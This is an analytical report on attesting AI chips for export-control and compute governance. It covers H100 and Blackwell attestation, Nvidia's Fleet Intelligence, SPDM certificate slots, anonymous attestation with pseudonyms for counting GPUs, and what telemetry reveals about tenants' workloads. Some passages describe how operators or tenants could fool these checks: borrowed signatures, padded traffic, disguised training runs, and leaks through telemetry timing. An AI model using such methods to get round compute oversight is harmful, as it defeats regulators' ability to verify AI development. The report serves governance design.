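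The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade association, came out against the bill in March 2026, while it was still before Congress. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, opposed any blanket mandate for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

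The bill's supporters can reply that it does not require new hardware. As introduced, it allows mechanisms in software or firmware and calls for techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. A delay check needs a key in the chip, a certificate from the manufacturer and a way to sign a random number. Every H100 already has all three for confidential computing. Nvidia also has its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, so at least one chipmaker considers some reporting from deployed chips workable.

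That is a good answer to the charge that location checks are infeasible, at least for recent Nvidia chips, but a weaker one to the charge that they are untested. Somebody would have to place and guard servers near the world's data centres, decide what to do about slow answers, and handle chips that their owners keep offline for security. Older chips and other makers' accelerators may lack a suitable key. The objection about trust doesn't depend on engineering. A foreign customer who learns that its GPUs must answer an American server will want to know what else they might reveal, and it cannot inspect Nvidia's closed firmware. The association's case is strongest against the further mechanisms that the Department of Commerce might require, since nobody has yet specified them.

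### Firmware and settings

Today's reports are best at proving which firmware a chip is running. A regulator would use them mainly to protect other checks. If the firmware included a function for locating the chip or counting its operations, the report would show that the operator had not replaced it with a version without that function. A regulator could also refuse chips running old firmware with known flaws.

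A GPU does not measure its own peak speed for the attestation report, and its TPP is calculated from the manufacturer's claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent laboratory to test the specifications of certain less powerful chips for export to China. Attestation can connect an individual chip with the model that the laboratory tested, but people with access to a sample have to do the test.

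### How much computing

The threshold of 12 million TPP limits computing capacity. A covered company that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has access to the same 12.8 million TPP as one that runs them continuously for a year. BIS therefore doesn't need a record of what the chips did, which makes its rule easier to check than most proposals for limiting AI training.

Those proposals usually set a limit on the total number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, 800 H100s do about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and would reach 10²⁵ in almost exactly a year. All 2,000 GPUs would need about five months. The regulator in the example would need to know how long the GPUs ran and at what fraction of their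 peak speed.

A chip could measure this total, but the H100's report doesn't include it. CC-On turns off the existing counters, so a manufacturer would have to add one that records only a running total, which could be signed once a month, for example.

Even with an exact count of the operations the AI company's GPUs did over the year, the regulator could not tell whether the company broke the agreed limit. A total of 10²⁵ operations could come from training one large model, which would break the limit, or from training fifty small ones or answering customers' questions, which would not. To tell these cases apart, the regulator has to know what kind of work the GPUs did and which of them worked on it together.

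### What kind of work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made rules depend on the kind of work chips do. In its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025), BIS determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and might therefore need a licence. In the November 2026 rule, BIS exempts computing power that covered companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

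No part of a GPU records whether it is training a model, running one or recommending products. All three consist largely of the same multiplications of large tables of numbers. In training, GPUs repeat a cycle of running the model on a batch of examples, calculating corrections to its weights, exchanging the corrections and updating the weights. In inference, the weights stay fixed, and activity rises and falls with customers' requests. An observer with access to memory activity or to the traffic between GPUs could often guess whether they were doing training or inference, but a tenant who wanted to mislead the regulator could pad the traffic or break up the cycle.

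The recommender exemption is even harder to check. Companies also train recommender systems, so training alone does not show a violation. The word "exclusively" also means that the tenant would have to show it never used the GPUs for anything else. BIS handles this by requiring a report from the supplier.

A machine image that runs only one fixed program, such as one that can only do inference, would replace the guess with a measurement. Somebody the regulator trusts would have to examine the program, and the tenant could not run anything else. A hospital group with one stable application might accept that, but an AI company that changes its code every day probably would not.

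### What the model can do

A regulator may also ask whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it refuses certain requests, or whether its developer tested it before release. Software inside the CVM could hash the model's weights as it loads them to establish which file is running, but the hash would contain no information about the model's behaviour. Two models with different hashes can behave almost identically, and a small change to the weights that removes a safeguard produces a new hash without showing what changed.

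Evidence of how a model behaves has to come from tests. A GPU can run the tests, and attestation can show that an agreed test program produced the result. This is one of several possible ways to check a property of a model without handing the model over. People still have to choose the test questions and decide which answers are acceptable.

The remote-access rule also covers a company with no Chinese owner if it provides its models to a Chinese company. The GPU that trained a model cannot record where the company sends the weights after training.

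### What each fact would require

A chip can attest to slightly more about a tenant's identity than about where a model is sent. It can confirm that whoever opened a session holds a particular cryptographic key, and a certificate from the operator or a public authority could link that key to a company's name. Identifying the company's owners then requires registers and know-your-customer checks.

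| Kind of fact | How someone can establish it | What the chip would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | The chip proves its identity with its key; a server infers the location from the reply time | Its own key and a random number |
| Firmware and settings | The chip measures them | Its own firmware and settings |
| Amount of computing | The chip could measure it, but the H100's report does not include it | A running total of its operations or working time |
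| Kind of work | An observer infers it from patterns, or the tenant runs a fixed program that the CPU has hashed | Memory activity and traffic between GPUs, or the identity of the program |
| Properties of the model, or safeguards | Someone tests the model; the chip can show which test ran | The weights, the test questions and the answers |
| Who the tenant is | Outside the machine, through contracts, registers and customer checks | At most a key that the tenant uses, which does not identify the tenant's owners |

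## How would one attestation root answer a tenant and a regulator separately?

Nvidia already uses the same attestation root for its customers' security checks and for government audits, though not on the same GPU at the same time. The audits rely on a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a software agent on each machine, and the agents report to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

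According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. BIS could then use its audits to check which chips a neocloud has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies only to "some" overseas providers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that the start date, the generations of chips covered and the consequences of refusing are still unknown.

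Nvidia had already taken a smaller step in Southeast Asia by requiring providers there to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites a Bloomberg report. The service was voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

### What Fleet Intelligence can attest

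Besides collecting operating data, the agent checks each GPU once a day or on demand. Nvidia describes the check in its announcement of the service:

1. The agent uses Nvidia's Attestation SDK, the software kit that tenants also use, to get a signed report from the GPU.
2. It sends the report to NRAS, the verifier that also serves confidential computing.
3. NRAS checks the report and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
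4. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it for use elsewhere.

Passing attestation means the GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with its firmware. The result doesn't include the GPU's location, which Nvidia estimates separately, using operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware.

In August 2026, Nvidia's installation notes for Linux, *DEB Installation* and *RPM Installation*, gave the same two limits. Attestation requires a Blackwell or newer GPU, and it "applies to non-CC mode systems". GPUs of the H100's generation can use the service only without attestation. News reports of the November requirement don't mention any change to these limits.

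For the 2,000 H100s in the example, the regulator would get no attestation from Fleet Intelligence, only what the agent collects on machines that the operator controls. If the operator replaced the H100s with Blackwell GPUs and both tenants used CC-On, Fleet Intelligence could attest the 1,000 GPUs that the operator kept but none of the 1,000 that it rented out.

A Blackwell GPU can sign reports with confidential computing on or off, but the Fleet Intelligence service doesn't collect the ones from CC-On mode. An earlier version of the Nvidia Attestation SDK worked only inside a tenant's CVM, while the current one supports both confidential and ordinary machines. On ordinary machines it can use Corelib, which Nvidia's *Introduction* presents as a library for collecting GPU reports outside confidential computing. Corelib returns firmware measurements, a nonce and the chip's certificates, much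 like the report a tenant gets.

### Getting a question to a GPU in CC-On

In both modes, requests and replies follow the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), a standard from DMTF, an association of hardware and software companies. The requester sends a nonce and asks for measurements, which the responder signs and returns.

Gu and colleagues found that on a GPU in CC-On, the requester is the Nvidia driver inside the tenant's CVM. No other virtual machine can use the GPU at the same time, and the firewall blocks most access from the host. The regulator doesn't need the tenant's session keys, since a signature is equally valid over an unencrypted connection. But the regulator's request has to reach the chip, and there are three ways to try to get it there.

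The tenant, here the AI company, can deliver the regulator's report. The regulator sends a nonce to the company, whose software in the CVM passes it to the GPU and returns the signed report. The company can't forge the report because it doesn't have the chip's key, and it can read the report before handing it over. It can also refuse to answer, or pass the nonce to a GPU in another building.

The operator could use the motherboard's management controller. Nvidia documents how a controller sends a nonce to a component and fetches signed measurements, using a network card as the example, and describes the same procedure for the switches in a rack. It is unclear whether a GPU in CC-On would respond. Nvidia has a specification for managing Hopper GPUs this way, but its *Collateral References* gives only the specification's title and document number. Nvidia also promises tenants that CC-On limits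 the management paths to anonymous information about the card's health, and a report signed with a chip's own key would identify the chip.

The third possibility is to request an attestation report when no tenant is using the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur advise operators to attest all their hardware before they create any CVMs, and an operator could send the resulting reports to the regulator as well. But if the AI company rents its 800 GPUs for a year, the regulator would receive reports only on the first day and the last.

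Having the tenant deliver the answer is the most practical of the three options, because it works with the H100 as it is. The operator would have to require tenants to answer in its rental contracts, and the regulator would have to treat a missing answer as a failed check. With a working management path, the regulator would not have to rely on tenants, but each tenant would have to trust that nothing else leaves the chip by the same route.

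### One report for both

The simplest design gives the tenant and the regulator the same report. Each of them needs its own nonce in it, or it could not tell whether the report is new. The GPU accepts one nonce per report, but the requester chooses it, so the two can share:

1. The hospital group and the regulator each create a random number.
2. The hospital group's software hashes the two numbers together and sends the result to the GPU as the nonce.
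3. The GPU signs its usual report.
4. The software sends the regulator the report, the certificates and the hospital group's random number.
5. The regulator repeats the hash to confirm that its own number went into the report, and then checks the signature and the certificates.

This requires no change to the chip, but the regulator receives everything in the standard report, along with the certificate for the chip's fused identity key.

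The certificate is the main problem, because the fused identity stays the same for the life of the chip. Anyone with two reports from the same GPU can link them, even if they were issued a year apart to different recipients.

If the regulator obtained the hospital group's attestation records, for example through a court order or a leak, it could match the certificates and learn which 200 GPUs the group rents and when the group added or returned some. The records contain no patient data, but the operator wants to keep its customer list secret and the regulator doesn't need it.

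The revocation check covers the chip's own certificate, so Nvidia can also see which chip someone is checking and when, unless the verifier uses a stored copy of the revocation data.

### A separate key for each recipient

SPDM lets a chip hold up to eight certificate chains, each in a numbered slot. A requester names the slot it wants when it asks for a report. The manufacturer's chain normally occupies slot 0. The GPU could keep Nvidia's chain there for tenants and a different chain in slot 1 for the regulator.

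The Open Compute Project, in which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, specifies how one device should answer different verifiers. The device may belong to several certificate systems at once, each with its own root key and verifier. It would store the certificates from each system and present the chain that the requester names.

In the example, enrolling a GPU and then checking it would go like this:

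1. The GPU creates a new key pair for the regulator.
2. It signs the new public key with its existing identity, which shows that a genuine H100 holds the private half.
3. An enrolment office checks this and issues a certificate under the regulator's own root.
4. The GPU stores the certificate in slot 1.
5. From then on, the regulator asks for reports under slot 1, and tenants ask under slot 0.

The two certificate chains must also certify different keys, because otherwise anyone could match the reports by comparing public keys. Support for several key pairs is fairly recent, and CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* requires SPDM version 1.3 or later. It covers Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity keys, and provides for three key pairs. An owner can add certificates after the chip has left the factory, so a regulator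 could enrol chips already in use if they follow this design.

Nvidia's hardware doesn't seem ready to answer a tenant and a regulator separately. Some of its boards have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that checks other components. According to Nvidia (2025), these chips don't support attestation certificates from anyone else. Nvidia also puts the certificate chain for its networking devices in slot 0 (Nvidia, 2026). The GPU's chain of five certificates leads only to Nvidia.

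Separate slots would hide less than they appear to. The enrolment office sees both the old identity and the new key, so it can keep a list that connects them. If the regulator runs the office, the second key hides very little from it. An independent office would help if it keeps its list secret. SPDM also lets a requester ask for a hash of every chain a chip holds. A regulator with direct access through the management controller could collect these hashes and use them to recognise the chip in a tenant's records. If the tenant delivers the request, the tenant's software can refuse to forward anything but slot 1.

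A new key also doesn't shorten the report. A requester can ask for selected measurements instead of all of them, as Nvidia's instructions for the network card show, so a regulator could request only the firmware version. To enforce that limit, either the chip's firmware would need a rule about which measurements go with which slot, or the tenant's software would have to reject requests that exceed the agreement.

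### A verifier that passes on less

A third party can also shorten the report after the GPU has signed it. NRAS already returns "a signed pass or fail report", in the words of Nvidia's licence terms. For a regulator, the exchange would go like this:

1. The regulator sends a nonce to the tenant, and the tenant's software passes it to the GPU.
2. The software encrypts the GPU's report and sends it to the verifier, so that the operator's network carries only ciphertext.
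3. The verifier checks the certificates and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. It removes the chip's identity and all the measurements, and signs a short statement, such as "genuine H100, approved firmware", together with the nonce.
5. The regulator checks the verifier's signature.

For the whole site, the verifier could reduce 2,000 reports to a single statement that 2,000 different GPUs responded and all passed. It can read each chip's permanent identity, so it can discard duplicates before counting.

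The regulator should receive the signed statement directly. Fleet Intelligence lets operators download reports on the integrity of their GPUs, but an operator could alter an unsigned report before passing it on.

This design needs no change to the chip either, and it fits today's practice best. Its weakness is that the verifier learns everything hidden from the regulator. It can link every report from the same GPU for years, and if it also serves tenants, it knows which GPUs each of them checked. A government with power over the verifier could demand those records, as the US government could from Nvidia, an American company that answers to BIS.

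A party other than the manufacturer can act as verifier. Intel's Trust Authority service handles attestation for Nvidia's H100 and B200, and a treaty could set up a neutral verifier. Tenants and the regulator could then use separate verifiers, so neither verifier would hold both sets of records. Anyone who obtained both sets could still match them, because the original reports contain the same certificate.

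The regulator has the opposite worry, that the verifier might pass chips that failed. The regulator could ask to see the full reports for a random 20 of the 2,000 GPUs. This would reveal the details of those 20 chips, and if the verifier had faked 10% of the results, the regulator would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one fake.

### Signatures that hide the chip

The designers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most personal computers, faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. Each TPM has a permanent key certified by its manufacturer. If the TPM had signed reports with that key, anyone who received them could have tracked the computer.

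Their first answer was a privacy authority, which gives the chip a second identity:

1. The chip creates a fresh signing key.
2. It sends the public half to the authority along with its permanent certificate.
3. The authority checks the certificate and issues a new one for the fresh key, encrypted so that only this chip can open it.
4. The chip signs its reports with the fresh key, and the recipient sees only the authority's certificate.

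The recipient knows that a genuine chip signed, but not which one. The authority knows which chip signed, much like the enrolment office for separate slots, and must be reachable whenever a chip needs a new identity.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removes the party that can make the connection. The chip holds a secret number. An issuer, usually the manufacturer, confirms that the chip is genuine and signs the secret without seeing it. When the chip later signs a report, it adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the chip has an issuer's signature on its secret without revealing the signature or the secret. Even the issuer can't tell which chip produced the report.

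The chip can also attach a pseudonym. To make one, it hashes an agreed name, such as the regulator's, into a number called the base, then raises the base to the power of the chip's secret. In a small example, two chips have the secrets 6 and 7, and each keeps only the remainder after dividing its result by 23. The regulator's name gives the base 2, and the name of a second country's inspectorate gives the base 3.

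| | Pseudonym for the regulator (base 2) | Pseudonym for the inspectorate (base 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with secret 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Chip with secret 7 | 13 | 2 |

The first chip's pseudonym will always be 18 with the regulator and 16 with the inspectorate. Anyone could work out the secret from numbers this small by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer can recover the secret or tell that two pseudonyms belong to the same chip. The zero-knowledge proof also covers the pseudonym, so the chip can't make up a different one.

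Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is a variant of direct anonymous attestation with better ways to exclude compromised chips. Intel used it for SGX, an earlier TEE for its processors, and services that checked SGX reports could choose between pseudonyms and full anonymity. For servers, Intel later moved to ordinary certificates, which let data centres check reports without contacting Intel each time, and it shut down the EPID service in 2025. Anonymous attestation has therefore worked at scale, although data centres did not keep using it.

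Nvidia's GPUs use ordinary certificates. Nvidia could probably add DAA in firmware, because the fused key already lets each GPU prove to an issuer that it is genuine. But a DAA signature takes longer to compute than an ordinary one, which would make location checks less precise unless they used distance bounding.

### Who learns what

In every design, a tenant that delivers the regulator's requests learns when the regulator makes them and can see what its own GPUs send. The operator learns that a check took place. It already knows its GPUs' serial numbers, so it learns little more from a report as long as the tenant encrypts the reply for the regulator or the verifier. The designs differ mainly in what they reveal to the regulator and the manufacturer.

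| Design | Regulator learns | Manufacturer learns | Who can link reports from one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report for both | The chip's permanent identity, its firmware and driver versions, all 64 hashes | Which chips the regulator looks up for revocation | Anyone who has the reports |
| Separate keys in SPDM slots | A key that only it uses, and the measurements it asks for | Which chips enrolled, if it helps to enrol them | The regulator, among its own reports; the enrolment office and anyone who can read all the slots, across recipients |
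| Filtering verifier | A pass or fail, or a total for the site | The full reports if it runs the verifier; otherwise perhaps the revocation lookups | The verifier |
| Privacy authority | A key with no name attached, and the measurements | Which chip holds which key, if it runs the authority | The regulator, while the key stays the same; the authority, across recipients |
| DAA or EPID with pseudonyms | A pseudonym that only it receives, and the measurements | Which chips have joined, but not their pseudonyms | The regulator, among its own reports |

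The designs also combine. A filtering verifier could receive pseudonymous reports, which would leave it with measurements but no permanent identities.

No signature scheme can hide a chip's identity from a regulator that has the operator's help. The operator knows which machine sits in which rack and who rents it. If it let the GPUs answer one rack at a time, the regulator could match each pseudonym with a rack and, from the operator's records, with a tenant. Unusual settings can also reveal the tenant. If the hospital group's 200 GPUs were the only ones with an old driver, a report that included the driver version would identify the hospital group regardless of which key signed it.

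### Counting 2,000 GPUs without naming them

If signatures are fully anonymous, the regulator can't use them to count GPUs. Suppose the operator has secretly sold 100 of its 2,000 GPUs. The regulator sends out 2,000 nonces, and 100 of the remaining GPUs sign twice. All 2,000 signatures are valid, and since no two of them can be linked, the regulator can't tell that any GPUs are missing.

Pseudonyms that are fixed for the regulator solve this. A GPU that signs twice under the regulator's name produces the same pseudonym twice.

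| What the operator does | Valid signatures | Different pseudonyms | What the regulator concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 2,000 GPUs, and each signs once | 2,000 | 2,000 | The declaration is correct |
| Has 1,900 GPUs, and 100 sign twice | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 are missing |
| Has 1,900 GPUs and borrows 100 signatures from its second site | 2,000 | 2,000 | Nothing, until it compares the two sites |

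In the last case, the borrowed GPUs also have to sign for the second site. If the regulator uses the same name everywhere, 100 pseudonyms appear on both sites' lists, an overlap it would miss if it used a different name for each site. It also has to ask both sites under that same name before the operator has any reason to claim that it has moved the chips.

The hospital group, as a tenant, still wants Nvidia's ordinary certificates for its own 200 GPUs, because it gains nothing from those GPUs being anonymous to it. Its records contain certificates and the regulator's list contains pseudonyms, so nobody can match the two by comparing them.

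Two further rules are necessary. First, the GPU or the tenant's software should accept a name only in a request that the name's owner has signed. Otherwise, the inspectorate could request a signature under the regulator's name and collect the same pseudonyms as the regulator, and the two could merge their files. Second, a chip should use the same secret each time it enrols. A chip that joined twice with different secrets would have two pseudonyms under one name and would be counted twice. The firmware should therefore derive the secret from the fused key, and the manufacturer should check at each enrolment that the secret is the same. DAA allows this check because the chip also gives the issuer a pseudonym, under the issuer's own name.

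How long a name should last depends on the rule the regulator enforces. If the regulator picks a new name every three months, it can count the GPUs each time but can't track any of them from one count to the next. That is enough to enforce a limit on the size of a site but not export controls, because an operator could send 100 GPUs to China in February and replace them with 100 others before the April count. With a permanent name, the regulator would see 100 familiar pseudonyms disappear and 100 new ones appear, but it could also track each GPU for as long as the chip exists.

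Countries in a multilateral treaty face the same choice. If each country uses its own name for each GPU, a GPU that two countries declare will count twice in the combined total. A common name would reveal the duplicate, but would also let the countries connect their records.

### Revoking a chip that has no name

Sooner or later someone will extract a key from a GPU, and every verifier will then have to reject that chip. With ordinary certificates, Nvidia revokes the chip's certificate, and verifiers find out at their next lookup. With pseudonyms, the work needed to reject the chip depends on what people know about it.

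The easiest case is a secret that has become public, because anyone can then calculate its pseudonym. If 100 secrets had leaked, the regulator would calculate 100 pseudonyms under its own name and look for them among its 2,000. With fully anonymous signatures, each report has a new random base, so the regulator would have to test every report against every leaked secret, a total of 200,000 calculations. Pseudonyms fixed for one verifier are therefore easier to check for leaked secrets, as well as easier to count.

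Revoking a chip is harder if the regulator has only a suspicious report and the chip's secret is still unknown. The regulator can strike the report's pseudonym off its own list, but it can't tell the hospital group which GPU to avoid. In EPID, the issuer handles this case by publishing the suspicious signature, and every chip must then include in each report a proof that it did not produce that signature. Each signature the issuer publishes adds one proof per report, so with 100 signatures on the list, the 2,000 GPUs would have to produce 200,000 extra proofs for every count, and the regulator would have to check them all.

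A stolen GPU is the most awkward case because the owner can report only a serial number, and the scheme is designed to prevent anyone from linking that to a pseudonym. The manufacturer could instead let each GPU's membership expire after three months. To renew, a GPU would have to show its ordinary certificate, and the manufacturer would refuse any GPU on a list of stolen chips. The manufacturer would learn which GPUs had renewed but not their pseudonyms. A stolen chip could still pass attestation for up to three months, and an operator that keeps its GPUs offline would need a way to transfer renewal data in and out.

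A privacy authority could deal with a stolen chip on the same day, because it keeps a list of which key belongs to which serial number. BIS has to find individual smuggled chips, so it has good reason to prefer such an authority, even though the authority could also identify every other chip. A regulator that only needs to know whether a site has more than 2,000 GPUs doesn't need anyone to keep that list. If it counted fewer GPUs than expected, it could send inspectors to read the serial numbers off the boards.

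## What does a governance report reveal about the tenant's workload?

A regulator that knows a GPU only by a pseudonym may still learn about the tenant's workload from the rest of the report. A signed statement of the chip's mode contains nothing about the workload, but a signed record of its power draw may be enough to infer whether the tenant is training a model, and sometimes what kind of model the tenant uses.

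The table ranks six possible reports from least to most revealing. The software hash comes last but doesn't fit the scale well, because what it reveals depends on which programs the reader can recognise.

| Report | What an observer could infer about the tenant | Available in CC-On? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and mode | Nothing about the work; at most which chips the tenant rents, if someone links the keys | Yes |
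| Daily compute total | How busy the tenant is and whether it is growing | No, the manufacturer would have to add a counter |
| Utilisation and memory bandwidth, second by second | Working hours, customer demand, training or inference | Unclear |
| Power trace | The same, and possibly the model's family and size | Unclear for the chip's own sensor; yes for a probe outside the chip |
| Performance counters | Number formats, the mix of operations, exchanges between GPUs | No |
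| Hash of the tenant's software | Nothing, or the exact program | Yes, in the CPU's report |

Two entries are unclear because Nvidia's public statements don't settle them. Nvidia (2025) lists dozens of functions that don't work with confidential computing, but doesn't mention routine telemetry such as power, temperature and utilisation readings. Nvidia has told researchers that telemetry should be off in confidential computing.

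### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia plans to require cloud providers outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service collects far more than a chip's identity and location. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 facts about each machine, which the service's agent sends once and then again when they change. It also gives a longer list of readings that the agent sends repeatedly.

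| Fields | What they could show about a tenant |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and permanent identifiers of GPUs, machines and disks; host names; network addresses | Which machines belong together and which chips moved |
| Versions of the operating system, driver, CUDA, container software and GPU firmware; time of last restart | An unusual setup that singles out one tenant |
| Disk size and space used | Growth of a dataset or of saved copies of a model |
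| Power, total energy, temperature, clock speeds, throttling | When the tenant works, and which phase of work it is in |
| GPU memory used, free and reserved | An upper limit on the size of the model on that GPU |
| Overall utilisation; activity of the memory and of the circuits for each number format | Training, inference or scientific computing |
| Use of the video encoder and decoder | Whether the tenant processes video |
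| Bytes sent and received over PCIe and NVLink | Whether GPUs in one machine work together, and how closely |
| Memory errors, driver faults, link errors | Mostly the health of the hardware |

Nvidia collects these fields to find faulty and idle hardware, and most are obviously useful for that. None contains a prompt, a patient record or a model weight, but some of Nvidia's stated reasons for collecting them directly concern the tenants' work. Nvidia says the energy counter helps in "understanding which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time", and that integer-circuit activity helps to analyse inference with compressed models.

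The agent sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the operator sees them on a dashboard. The operator can also read them directly from the agent. Nvidia (2026) says the agent also monitors network use and containers. NRAS receives only the attestation reports. According to its announcement, Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data from all its customers to improve its failure predictions. The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list a location and the result of the integrity check among the service's records.

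BIS needs only a few of the fields in the table to check a provider's chips and their locations, but the other fields are on the same servers.

The agent's source code is public, so a tenant can check what it sends. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and under the customer's control, but in an ordinary cloud that customer is usually the operator. In the example, the AI company and the hospital group would have no say over an agent on the host. CC-On changes this, because the host can't use a GPU that belongs to a tenant's CVM. Nvidia also offers the service to cloud tenants, so the hospital group could install the agent inside its own CVM, but the profiling fields would probably stay empty there.

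### What researchers have inferred from such data

A GPU's power draw changes with its work. Each training cycle ends with a weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws less power than the calculations around it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

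CC-On probably wouldn't prevent this, since the GPU does the same calculations in that mode and the probe works without any support from the chip. However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. A large training run may update its weights less than once every five seconds, so an observer would need longer recordings.

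Readings taken much less often can answer the same question. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's software provides once a second, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. If the hospital group's work resembled the test cases, a single check of its 200 GPUs would flag about six by mistake.

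Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Most disguises failed, but Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against the most difficult one.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it never touches weights, training data or program code. It does collect power and temperature readings, which can reveal details of the model being run. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues recorded both signals from an Nvidia A40, an older data-centre GPU, seven times a second for two minutes while it ran inference. They identified the family of a public language model with 95% accuracy and of a public image model with 91%. For models they had built themselves, they also determined the number of layers and of attention heads (parts of a layer that relate words to one another) with 100% accuracy.

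These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording, and their classifier chose from a short list of models they had already recorded. An observer would have no recordings of the AI company's unreleased model, but might still estimate its size. The hospital group is more exposed because it probably uses a public model that anyone can run and record.

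Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, which replied that users with sensitive work, including confidential computing, should disable telemetry. Nvidia also said it was carefully considering how much more telemetry it could safely expose. It thus treats the power readings as sensitive, even though Fleet Intelligence collects them on ordinary machines.

Finer measurements can reveal more. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) surveys earlier work, including experiments that used physical measurements to recover model weights and private inputs from ordinary processors, microcontrollers and several kinds of specialised chip. Those experiments needed access to the hardware and much more detailed data than one reading a second.

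Gloria Z warns that network traffic could also reveal who made certain requests, because someone who knows when they were made could match those times with the volume of traffic at a machine. If the hospital group had one specialist on duty at night, a peak in traffic at 3 a.m. could show when that specialist used the system, even if all the traffic were encrypted.

### The counter conflict

Suppose the AI company declares that one H100 spent a day on inference and did 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Several Fleet Intelligence fields could be used to test this declaration. One gives the share of time that the tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, were active. If they ran at the H100's peak speed whenever they were active, 40% activity over a day would come to roughly the declared total. Another field gives memory activity, which is usually high while a model generates text.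 The NVLink counters would show whether the GPU kept exchanging large amounts of data with neighbouring GPUs, as it would in most large training runs.

All these fields come from the profiling counters that CC-On disables. Both the regulator and a spying operator would use them to learn what the chip is doing. Gloria Z also describes this conflict. Counters help compare declared work with actual use, but the CounterSEVeillance attacks showed that they can expose secrets when a processor does different operations for different values. Those attacks were on AMD's CPUs, and it is less certain how much a GPU's counters would reveal about a tenant's data.

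The conflict is less severe if the regulator only wants to know what kind of work a GPU does. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, a system by Xu and colleagues (2026) that reads 24 detailed counters to distinguish types of inference. WAVE reached 87% to 93% accuracy, but the tool that reads its counters made the work 13 to 54 times slower. Rahman and Tajdari detected training without those counters and without a measurable slowdown. The two systems classify different things, so their accuracy isn't comparable, but a regulator that only wants to know whether a GPU is training doesn't seem to need the detailed counters.

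The amount of computing a tenant did is harder to establish without tensor-core readings. Overall utilisation measures how much of the time the GPU was running some program, not how many operations it did, and energy use depends on the program as well as the amount of work. A regulator enforcing a limit on operations would therefore want the tensor-core figure, but wouldn't need it every second. An observer would need frequent readings to reconstruct the tenant's work, so a counter that adds up activity inside the chip and releases only a daily total would satisfy the regulator while revealing very little about that work.

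### An information budget

One way to compare reports is to count the bits they contain. An 8-bit utilisation reading every second produces 86,400 × 8 = 691,200 bits per GPU per day. No observer can extract more information than that from the readings. The real amount is smaller, because each reading usually resembles the one before it.

| Report | Upper limit per GPU per day |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
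| Compute total, rounded to 1% of the maximum | 6.7 bits |
| Average utilisation for each hour, at 8 bits | 192 bits |
| Utilisation every second, at 8 bits | 691,200 bits |
| Nine signals every second, at 8 bits each | 6.2 million bits |
| Power at 10 million readings a second, at 8 bits | 6.9 trillion bits |

A yes-or-no answer usually carries less than one bit. If the regulator expects a "yes" on 99 days out of 100, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. The limits on how much reports can reveal hold only if the reports leave at fixed times. Otherwise, a program could send information by making a report early or late.

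The budget is most useful against deliberate leaks. Code hidden in the GPU's software could leak secrets by varying the utilisation. One GPU's daily series could carry a 256-bit encryption key 2,700 times over, but leaking the key through one yes-or-no answer a day would take 256 days. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.12 trillion bits of weights, which would take more than five years to leak even through the combined series from all 800 of the AI company's GPUs.

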